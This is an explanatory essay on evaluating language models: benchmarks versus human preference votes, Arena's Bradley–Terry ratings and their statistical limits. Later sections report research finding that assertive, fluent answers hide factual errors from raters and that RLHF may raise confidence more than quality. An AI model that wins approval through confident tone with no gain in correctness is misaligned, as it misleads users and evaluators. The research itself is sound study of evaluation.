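| Fix a bug in a software library | Whether the code passes the tests, and whether its formatting follows the project's rules | Whether other programmers can understand and maintain it |
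| Write a two-sentence note about a neighbour's parcel | The number of sentences, the day and the house number | Whether the tone suits the neighbour |
| Summarise a news article | The length, and whether each statement agrees with the article | Which points matter most and whether the summary is clear |
| Write a wedding speech | The length, the names and any facts the user supplied | Whether it is funny, moving and right for the couple |

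Some of these checks still need a person. A program can count the sentences in a summary, but comparing each statement with the article takes careful reading. Checking a statement is a more definite task than deciding which of two summaries is better, because the reader can point to the line in the article that supports or contradicts the statement.

For mixed tasks, it makes sense to check outputs first and then ask for preferences among those that pass. A wedding speech that gets the bride's name wrong shouldn't win because it has better jokes. METR's maintainers worked in this order, mostly reviewing code that had already passed its tests. A faulty check can discard good outputs before anyone reads them, so METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed. Anyone who filters outputs automatically would benefit from reading a sample of the rejects too.

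## Whether benchmark scores predict human judgement

A benchmark can leave out most of what people do with a model and still put models in the right order. Universities admit students partly on exam results because students with higher marks tend to do better once they arrive, even though few lectures resemble an exam. Psychologists say a test has predictive validity when its scores predict some other result that the tester cares about. If benchmark scores predict which models people will prefer, the missing tasks matter much less, and developers could skip a lot of slow, expensive human evaluation.

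### The Llama 2 study

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, used four versions of Llama 2 Chat, a family of chat models from Meta, to test whether benchmark scores predict human judgement. The versions had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model whose count is the usual measure of its size. The researchers scored each version on 160 benchmarks, counting parts of larger benchmarks separately.

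The researchers also paid 2,104 annotators to compare the four Llama models with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The comparisons covered 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three annotators rated each comparison on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer Llama) to 7 (strongly prefer GPT-3.5). The prompts included a question about the world's tallest mountain and a request for a friendlier way to tell someone to stop parking in the user's space.

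The researchers sorted the requests by type, which gave 55 human scores for each model, and correlated each type's scores with each benchmark. In every broad area, benchmark scores on average correlated strongly with people's preferences. HellaSwag was among the best predictors, as were MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology.

Some narrower categories were exceptions. Models with higher scores on most benchmarks tended to do worse with annotators on safety and on two adversarial categories, dishonesty and harmfulness. Open question answering was uncorrelated with most benchmarks, which surprised the researchers because some of the benchmarks consist of such questions. Language assistance, the category that includes the parking note, was also uncorrelated, which matters because people often ask models to rework their writing.

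Schaeffer and colleagues then fitted a formula to three of the models, used it to predict the fourth model's human scores from its benchmark scores, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. Most predictions were close to the real scores, but the researchers warn against reading too much into a result from four models.

### Why four models are too few

The four models differ mainly in size. Larger models of the same family usually do better at most things, so any two results that improve with size will correlate across the four. Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate in the same way across four children aged 4, 7, 10 and 13, but shoe size would barely predict vocabulary in a class of ten-year-olds. Someone choosing between rival models is usually comparing models of similar size, so the correlation across these four is weak evidence that benchmark scores will help them choose.

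With only four models, a benchmark can also match human preferences by chance. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a benchmark unrelated to people's preferences would still have a 1 in 24 chance of matching their ranking exactly. Among 160 such benchmarks, about seven would match it and another seven would reverse it. Schaeffer and colleagues found it promising that every human category had at least some benchmarks that correlated or anticorrelated with it, but with so few models this would probably happen anyway.

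They also used singular value decomposition to look for hidden structure in the whole table of 8,800 correlations. This method breaks a table into independent patterns, and the number of nonzero singular values is the number of patterns needed to rebuild it. They found three nonzero values and took this to mean that three underlying dimensions explained most of the results.

With four models, a table of correlations between benchmarks and human scores can have at most three independent patterns, because a correlation uses only each score's distance from the average. Suppose the models score 50, 55, 65 and 70 on a benchmark. The average is 60, and the distances are −10, −5, +5 and +10. These distances always add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth, and each benchmark or human score comes down to three free numbers. Random numbers would almost certainly have produced three patterns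 as well. The first pattern was much the strongest, which is informative about the data, but a general improvement with model size would produce that too.

The predictions have a similar weakness, because with about 150 benchmark scores to draw on and only three models to fit, countless formulas fit perfectly. A good prediction for the 13-billion-parameter model may mean only that it falls between the smaller and larger models. A stricter test would check whether benchmark scores predict preferences better than the parameter count does.

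### Ten models of the same size

A more recent experiment compared models of the same size. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model, which has about 30 billion parameters, for up to six days. Visitors to a conference and a website then put their own questions to pairs of the resulting models and voted without knowing which model was which.

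Overall benchmark results and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73. With ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be chance, so there is probably a real link, though its strength is uncertain. The correlation with human ratings varied a great deal between individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat requests, with a model judge grading the answers | 0.95 |
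| Arena-Hard | Chat requests, with a model judge grading the answers | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

The model with the best AIME score ranked eighth out of ten among voters. It had learned to reason at great length before answering, which helped with competition problems. In the arena, its reasoning used up the available space in 8.6% of answers, and the site had to prompt it for a final reply.

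The two best predictors were the tests most similar to what they were predicting. Even this kind of test is less reliable across other sets of models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports an average agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking equivalent to putting about 74% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days of training. In human ratings, eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's own version of the same model. Benchmark scores hardly changed, and their changes showed little correlation with the changes in human ratings (−0.19). With only ten models and small, noisy changes, a moderate link could have gone undetected. Still, a developer would have learned little from these benchmarks about whether the new version was better than the old one.

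How well benchmarks predict human judgement also depends on their language. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated above 0.80 with votes on the models' Basque answers. Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average, and some English and Spanish ones had large negative correlations, because models that improved in Basque got worse in the other languages.

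### Reweighting benchmark questions

If some questions predict preferences better than others, a benchmark could give those questions more weight. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* with a method called BenchAlign. It starts with models already ranked by preference and learns a weight for every question, so that the preferred model in each pair tends to get the higher total score.

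In an invented example, model A answers questions 1 and 2 correctly, and model B answers only question 3. With equal weights A wins by 2 to 1, but people prefer B. The method assigns each pair a penalty:

penalty = log(1 + e^−(*s* − *t*))

Here *s* is the preferred model's total and *t* is the other model's. With equal weights, *s* − *t* is −1 and the penalty is 1.31. If the weights change to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, B wins by 0.9 to 0.5 and the penalty falls to 0.51. BenchAlign adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of these penalties over all pairs. The weights can then be used to rank models that have no preference data.

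Gutierrez and colleagues used results from 4,364 models on about 21,000 questions. In one test, they learned the weights from smaller models, then ranked models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table gives the share of pairs ranked in the right order, where guessing would get 50%.

| Scoring method | Helpfulness, first target ranking | Helpfulness, second target ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All questions count equally | 54.2% | 48.0% |
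| Best single task | 67.5% | 62.1% |
| Reweighted questions | 77.8% | 62.0% |

The first column shows a substantial improvement, which holds for models much larger than those used to set the weights. In the second column, reweighting did no better than picking the one task that best matched the target. The equal-weight scores barely correlated with that target, and Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method needs a benchmark that already correlates somewhat with the preferences.

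Human votes on thousands of models don't exist, so the target rankings came from reward models, which predict people's ratings. The experiment therefore shows that benchmark questions can predict a reward model's ranking. It is still unknown whether they can predict people's votes equally well. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) applies a similar approach to audio models and fits the weights to satisfaction ratings from real people.

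The method also usually needs a lot of data, roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 well-chosen models could be enough, but the researchers identified these by trying many groups and found no way to pick them in advance.

Testing on unseen models matters because a search through many tasks is likely to find one that closely matches human ratings of a small set of models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared benchmark results with Chatbot Arena ratings for 13 models and found a correlation of about 0.97 for one task, a version of the question-answering test HotpotQA. That correlation may be weaker for other models.

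### Leading models in late 2026

For buyers, the comparison is most useful among the top-ranked models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index leaves out leaderboards based on votes, so it can serve as a separate check on Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena. The October index positions below come from *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and the November positions come from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Arena's text ranking is from 22 November, and the web development ranking for the same week comes from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results.

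| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Arena: text | Arena: web development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | One of the top two, November | 8th | 1st |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | One of the top two, November | Not in the top 15 | 5th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Joint first, October | 5th | 2nd |
| GPT-6 Astra | Joint first, October | Not in the top 15 | 7th |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Behind the leaders, October | 2nd | Not in the top 10 |

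The index ranks models differently from Arena's text votes. No OpenAI model was in Arena's top 15 for text, although very new models may not yet have had enough votes to appear. The web development votes are closer to the index, perhaps because web development has more in common with the coding tests in many benchmarks.

Some of the mismatch means little because voters barely distinguish the leading models. Under Arena's rating formula, the top text model should win only about 55% of votes against the fifteenth, and several neighbouring models are effectively tied. But Gemini 4 Argon's Arena lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is larger than the margins of error on their ratings, even though Fable 5.2 scores higher on the index.

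The two kinds of ranking should agree better over a wider range of models, since hardly anyone would prefer a chatbot from 2023 to a current one. Epoch AI warns that comparisons over long periods inflate correlations between benchmarks, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The range of model sizes in the Llama 2 study has the same effect.

### From a ranking to a particular use

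Even with a correct ranking, a buyer would still need to find out whether the best model overall is also the best for their own work, and whether it is good enough. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

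In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 Arena votes on 105 models from 2024 and 2025. They used a benchmark index on which the models averaged 44 points. When two answers were equal in accuracy, style and other measured features, the one from a model scoring ten points higher won only 53% of the time. This figure understates how well benchmarks can predict votes, because high-scoring models also win by giving more accurate and better-formatted answers. In a simpler version of the analysis, adjusting for such features cut the link between benchmark scores and winning by about half.

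The same researchers simulated users with the range of tastes they had estimated from the votes. For 53% of these users, the best of ten models differed from the best one for the average user. That share may be too high, since some of the apparent variation between people could come from individuals wanting different things on different days. Accuracy also varied between answers from the same model. Differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in how accurate a judge found the answers, so a model's average accuracy is a weak guide to the accuracy of any one reply.

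All these predictions require human votes or ratings, first to learn which benchmarks matter and later to check that the relationship still holds for models trained differently. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that if a reliable human ranking already exists, it is unclear why anyone needs a reweighted benchmark to reproduce it. The best answer is that the benchmark could save work on the next hundred models, provided people still judge a few of them. A company with forty candidate models could reasonably use benchmark scores to drop the weakest thirty-five, then have its own staff compare answers from the rest.

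## Preference as a common measure across tasks

When a company asks its staff to compare answers from five models, their requests will have little in common. One person needs a spreadsheet formula and another needs a retirement speech, and no single scoring rule suits both. The third premise in the case for human feedback is that a person can compare two outputs for the same request, whatever the task. If this is true, the company can count how often each model wins and include wins on the formula and the speech in the same tally.

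### Why a comparison needs no answer key

The designer of a benchmark has to decide in advance what a good answer looks like, whereas in a comparison the person who made the request can decide after reading both answers. Someone who asked for the note about the parcel can notice that answer B sounds too formal without having specified a friendly tone beforehand, or even having realised that tone matters. Comparisons also don't require anyone to define note-writing as a task or decide how much of a test it should make up.

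Preference voting is easy to carry over to new kinds of work. *DSArena* (2026), which presents a platform for comparing models on data science, lists earlier platforms for code completion and for questions about scientific literature. Users of the new platform vote on whole analytical reports, which may be PDFs or sets of slides. They also give reasons for their votes, which is useful because a vote alone does not show what standard the voter applied.

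Voters apply different standards. Arena tells its visitors that "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" The total shows which model more people preferred, but it doesn't measure any one quality, such as accuracy.

### Ratings and choices

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose pairwise votes over scores because it is hard to get many different people to grade by the same standard. Suppose a generous rater would give answer X 4 out of 5 and answer Y 5, while a strict rater would give them 2 and 3. Both prefer Y, but if the generous rater sees only X and the strict rater only Y, X wins by 4 to 3. If each rater instead chooses between the two answers, Y gets both votes, and the difference in generosity has no effect.

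Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, express the distinction as a simple rule. A voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below the voter's own threshold of acceptable quality, and otherwise picks the better one. Rejecting both depends on that threshold, while picking one depends mostly on the two answers. For this reason, psychologists since Louis Thurstone in the 1920s have expected comparisons to be more stable than judgements against a threshold.

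Voters on Arena can choose "both are bad" instead of picking a winner. Chen and colleagues analysed about 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that time. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

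The two kinds of judgement also give very different pictures of progress. The same researchers estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). Someone tracking only the rejections would have missed more than a year of rapid improvement. But a choice between two answers can't show whether either was good enough to use, which is a reason to collect both.

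### How Arena collects votes

Arena still runs its comparisons in much the same way as it did in 2023:

1. A visitor types in a request of their own. Arena doesn't supply any questions.
2. Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them.
3. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, then votes for one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.
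4. Arena reveals the models' names and picks new models for the next request.
5. Arena pools the vote with everybody else's and calculates a rating for each model.

The models stay anonymous so that people judge the answers and not the brand. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or company by name, since a visitor could otherwise ask each model who made it. Their system favoured pairs of models whose result was still uncertain. In one simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800.

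The site began in April 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a group of university researchers. By January 2024, it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over three million votes by April 2025. The project has since become a company, and Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes of all kinds. The text ranking for 22 November 2026 used 9,241,799 votes on 427 models.

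*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena has annualized revenue of $100 million from selling detailed performance analysis to AI developers and other companies. Some of its customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks. Developers also try out unreleased models on the site.

Voters are unpaid and anonymous, so they may not read the answers carefully. To check this, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley judge a sample of the same comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts online. The students agreed with the voters between 73% and 83% of the time, and with one another 79% of the time on one set of comparisons and 90% on another. The votes therefore usually matched the judgements of careful readers, although voters missed some factual errors. However, these comparisons were between GPT-4 Turbo and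 much weaker models, and agreement would probably be lower for two models of similar quality.

### The Bradley–Terry model

With 427 models there are about 91,000 possible pairs. Many of these pairs never meet, because Arena retires old models as new ones arrive. To rank all the models together, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a single strength, *s*, and calculates the chance that one beats another from the difference:

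P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*A − *s*B)))

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If A and B are equally strong, the difference is 0, exp(0) is 1, and each has a 50% chance. As A's lead grows, its chance approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Arena reports strengths on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The same formula then becomes

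P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes. The odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(1.78), or about 100 points. If B leads C by the same amount, A leads C by 200 points. The odds multiply to about 3.16 to 1, so the formula predicts that A will beat C about 76% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly.

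The table shows what some leads mean in practice. The two real examples use Arena's text ratings from 22 November 2026.

| Lead | Predicted share of votes, ignoring ties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 51% | Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) against Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) |
| 100 points | 64% | A against B |
| 200 points | 76% | A against C |
| 222 points | 78% | Gemini 4 Carbon against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model |
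| 400 points | 91% | Ten wins for every loss |

Even the best text model on the site can be expected to lose more than a fifth of its votes against a small model that costs far less to run. Many requests are easy enough for both models, and some voters will prefer the weaker model's answer.

Real votes never fit the formula perfectly. If A beat C only 70 times in 100, no set of ratings could match all three results. A computer would then search for the ratings with the lowest total penalty, scoring each vote with the same penalty that BenchAlign uses to reweight benchmark questions. The best fit here puts neighbouring models 83 points apart. It predicts that A beats B and B beats C 62% of the time each, and that A beats C 72% of the time, missing each result by about two percentage points.

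Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a buyer can't judge a model from a score of 1,527 alone. Similarly, a model with 1,500 points for text and 1,550 for web development isn't necessarily better at web development, because the second ranking compares it with different models and has its own starting point.

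### How many votes a lead needs

If A wins 520 of 1,000 votes against B, it appears to be slightly ahead. But the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031

or about three percentage points. A's true share could be anywhere from 49% to 55%, which in rating points means anything from 8 points behind to 36 points ahead. This result is not distinguishable from a tie. A would need to keep up its 52% over about 2,400 votes before chance became an unlikely explanation, and a 51% share would take about 9,600.

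Arena gets more precision than this from the same number of votes on a pair, because each model's rating also draws on its results against other models. Even so, the leaders are often too close to separate. In early September 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 ± 4 points from 72,099 votes. In late November, only two points separated seventh place from tenth. The news site treats gaps within the margin of error as ties, and it is sensible for buyers to do the same.

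More votes reduce only random error. They don't correct for voters who differ from the people who will use the model, or for a formula that describes preferences poorly.

### What a single rating assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all models lie on one scale of strength, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. A group's preferences can break this rule even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each model wins half its votes overall, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts a 50% split for every pair instead of the actual two-to-one split.

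Chiang and colleagues point out that they can still calculate valid margins of error when the formula's assumptions fail. But those margins apply to the best-fitting ratings, and even very precise ratings can wrongly predict the result of a particular matchup. The safest evidence for comparing two models is a large number of direct votes between them.

A rating also can't distinguish a contest between two excellent models from one between two terrible ones. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, try to recover this information from the "both are bad" votes. They add an imaginary bad model with a strength of 0 as a fixed reference point, and set

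P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*A) + exp(*s*B))

If both models have a strength of 0, a third of voters should reject both. If both have a strength of 1.39, exp(*s*) is about 4 for each, and a ninth of voters should reject both. An ordinary Bradley–Terry rating would show the models as evenly matched in both cases. The extra information is valuable, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the reference point moves, since voters became more likely to reject the same pair of models over time.

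Every vote also counts the same, however much depends on the answer. One voter may have chosen the slightly livelier of two poems, while another chose the only database query that worked. Pairwise voting gives both tasks a common measure by leaving out how much better the winner was and how much that mattered to the user.

### The mix of prompts

Arena avoids some of the coverage problem that affects benchmarks, because no designer has to think of the tasks. Chiang and colleagues sorted its early prompts into 600 topics, and the largest made up only about 1% of the prompts. The tasks are varied but not necessarily representative, because the mix depends on who visits the site and what they choose to ask. That mix can have a large effect on the ratings.

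Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. On the rating scale, these are leads of about 590 and 23 points. The 590-point lead is a very rough estimate because there were so few prompts, and another language model judged the answers instead of people. Still, a site used mostly by programmers would show a much larger gap between these two models than one used mostly by film fans.

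For other pairs of models, the mix of tasks can determine which one ranks first, as it can on a benchmark. Frick and colleagues estimated how often OpenAI's o1-mini would beat GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from the same company, on various topics. They predicted that o1-mini would do much better than GPT-4o on arithmetic and much worse on suspenseful horror stories.

Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoyed trying new models. They warned that prompts typed into a chat site might not resemble the use of models in businesses or specialised fields. Arena has grown enormously since then, and its visitors have probably become more varied, but they still choose to visit a site for comparing chatbots. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government platform that also uses Bradley–Terry ratings. It lists the mix of prompts, the user population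 and self-selection as influences on the platform's ranking, and recommends reading the positions as indicative.

The company that runs a voting site also influences the mix of prompts. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it started counting these votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the new votes involved longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. Voters also favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to its formula to correct for both biases, much as it does for the style of answers.

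### Rankings for categories and single prompts

One remedy is to calculate separate ratings for different kinds of prompts. Arena has a "Hard" category, which contains about a third of its prompts, and in November 2025 it added an "Expert" category with the most demanding 5.5%. At the same time it introduced eight rankings for occupational fields, including law and government, medicine and healthcare, and business and finance. A hospital, for example, can now compare models using only the votes on medical prompts.

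*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that the type of prompt can affect the order of the top models. In an analysis of about 140,000 Arena votes, one model ranked third on the baseline measure, with a margin of error spanning several places. On prompts that made very specific demands, it ranked first, and the margin of error included only first place.

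But narrow categories run short of votes. In December 2025, one of Arena's smaller text rankings had 52,096 votes for 178 models. The model in first place had only 179 votes and a margin of error of 47 points, so its true position could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th. Frick and colleagues estimated that a stable ranking for SQL, a database query language, would need 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes. SQL made up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so collecting that many would take 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total. A ranking for one particular kind of SQL query would take far more.

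Their alternative is to train a language model to predict the ranking for any prompt. They start with an existing model and replace its final layer, which normally produces text, with one that produces a Bradley–Terry strength for each chatbot. They then train it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. Because the model is trained on all the votes together, votes on Python prompts can improve its predictions for SQL prompts.

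Frick and colleagues tested the method on 41,507 votes held out of the training data. Arena's overall ranking predicted these votes better than a coin toss, and prompt-specific rankings improved on the overall ranking by several times that margin. They also built a router, a program that sends each request to the chatbot predicted to be strongest. In January 2025, their best router reached 1,389 points on Arena, while the best of the 34 chatbots it could choose from had 1,364. A 25-point lead means winning only about 54% of votes, but it required no improvement to the chatbots themselves. The lead was 51 points when they compared the router's score in its weakest category with the best single chatbot's score in its own weakest category.

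An office that has saved a sample of its own requests could use the method to rank chatbots for its own mix of work without collecting any votes. For Chinese and maths prompts, Frick and colleagues found that averaging the predictions for 100 to 250 prompts gave a ranking close to the one from actual votes in those categories. The office's ranking couldn't include a new chatbot until enough people had voted on it and someone had retrained the predictor.

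Changing the mix of prompts doesn't change who voted. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied more than 100,000 comparisons on a platform run by the data company Scale and found that profession, as well as topic, strongly affected which models people preferred. If a law firm ran its own requests through the predictor, the ranking would still be based on what Arena's visitors like in a contract clause. The firm's lawyers could vote instead, but 400 votes on a pair of models would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so they could identify a clear favourite but not separate two close rivals.

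## What an overall preference score leaves out

When the law firm's lawyers choose between two drafts of a clause, their votes show which draft they preferred. The fourth premise in the case for human feedback is that such choices track quality well enough to measure it. But people can only judge what they notice, and some faults are much easier to notice than others.

### Perceived quality, correctness and usefulness

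Suppose a cyclist asks two models how to remove the left pedal from a bike. Model A answers: "Pedals can be stubborn, so put a little oil on the thread and wait ten minutes. Then fit a 15 mm spanner and turn it anticlockwise, as you would with any bolt. If it sticks, lean on the spanner." Model B answers: "Turn it clockwise." B is right, because a left pedal has a reverse thread. Turning it anticlockwise tightens it, and leaning on the spanner tightens it further. Many people would still prefer A's answer, which is friendly and thorough.

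Perceived quality is how good an answer seems to the person judging it. Correctness is whether its statements are true, and usefulness is whether it helps the user do what they set out to do. A's answer has the higher perceived quality, but B's is correct and more useful. An answer can also be correct but not very useful. For example, "The left pedal has a reverse thread" won't help someone who doesn't know what a reverse thread is.

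A preference vote records perceived quality. The cyclist would discover A's mistake when trying the advice, but people can vote before they try it, and an annotator may not have a bike to test it on.

### Which faults lower a rating

Hosking and colleagues tested how well an overall score reflects specific faults. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models and human writers. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten faults, including refusal, factual error, self-contradiction, bad grammar, harmful content and claims to do things a chatbot can't do. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Because the groups were separate, the list of faults couldn't influence the overall ratings.

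The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each fault lowered the overall score. The calculation works like a set of deductions:

predicted score = score without faults − sum of the deductions for the faults present

If a refusal lowered the score by 1.5 and a factual error lowered it by 0.2 (both numbers are invented), an output that would otherwise score 4 would get 2.5 if it refused the request and 3.8 if it contained a false statement. In the real data, refusal had the largest deduction, and factual errors and inconsistencies with the request had much smaller ones. Four faults had no deduction, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much people mind them.

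The small deduction for factual errors could mean that people noticed the errors and didn't mind them, or that they never noticed. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because the people who gave the overall ratings didn't mark the faults. Annotators also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and unreliable marks tend to make a deduction look smaller than it is. The marks were also yes-or-no, so a slightly wrong date counted the same as a dangerously wrong dose.

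To check that annotators were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an output that a model had written for a different request. Annotators rated these misplaced outputs lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced outputs as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though pairing an output with the wrong request doesn't make it less accurate or consistent. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an output and then find faults that fit it. If so, asking about each fault separately doesn't produce fully independent judgements.

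### Confident wording

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of 1,500 outputs. They told the models, for example, to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, or to use simple or complex language. Annotators couldn't see these instructions. Separate groups then rated overall quality, marked faults, and rated how assertive and complex each output was.

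Telling a model to sound confident might also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each fault themselves to estimate the real error rates. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive outputs than in cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in those with an ordinary tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which left less room for false statements.

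This is good evidence that tone affects people's ability to spot errors, though the researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. They also had to leave refusals out of the comparison, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Complex language had less effect. Crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly changed with it, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex outputs.

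Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't show that confidence causes high ratings, since a good answer may also come across as more confident. But outputs generated with a hidden instruction to be assertive got slightly higher quality ratings, and those with a hidden instruction to be cautious got the lowest. This is some evidence that confidence affects ratings, although extra refusals among the cautious outputs may explain part of their drop.

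Hosking and colleagues also compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B. At the same quality rating, Llama 2's answers sounded more assertive. Its tone also changed more in response to the instructions. When asked how to make sloe gin, it normally warned that this might be illegal, but when instructed to be assertive, it called the drink "perfect for any occasion". The researchers took these results as preliminary evidence that RLHF may increase confidence more than quality.

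The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models differed in size, training data and base model. Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, though by a different method. A proper test would start with two copies of one base model and use RLHF on only one of them. Command's results do show that an answer can get a good rating without sounding especially confident.

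More recent votes suggest that confident wording has little direct appeal on average. Fradkin and colleagues analyzed Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using a language model to label answers as assertive or tentative. With accuracy and other measured features held equal, both kinds won slightly less than half the time, though users' tastes varied widely. This is consistent with the finding that people miss errors in assertive answers, since an assertive tone could hide a mistake even from voters who don't particularly like it.

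### Whether people notice errors in fluent answers

Current models write more fluently than the ones Hosking and colleagues tested, which could make the remaining errors harder to spot. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. A survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) suggests one reason. Among participants who had encountered hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), 58% said they identified them mainly by poor content quality, a warning that a well-written false answer doesn't give. Participants could report only the hallucinations they had caught.

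*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is tiny, and most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, where factual errors matter less.

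Citations can make a claim look well sourced even when they don't support it. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes on models that search the web and cite what they find. Answers with more citations that supported a claim tended to win (coefficient 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Voters on scientific questions seem more careful. *SciArena* (2025) reports that voters on its platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that inconsistencies between an answer's citations and its reference list lowered the answer's win rate by about ten percentage points. Voters may penalise these inconsistencies because they can spot them without opening a source.

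### How much accuracy affects votes

Voters still reward accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, and accuracy affected votes more than any other feature they measured. The table shows their estimates for a voter with average tastes. "Longer" means longer by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between answers. The last two rows add the separate effects of length and accuracy.

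| Answer X | Answer Y | X's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 10 | Accuracy 7, same length | 57% |
| Accuracy 7 | Accuracy 3, same length | 73% |
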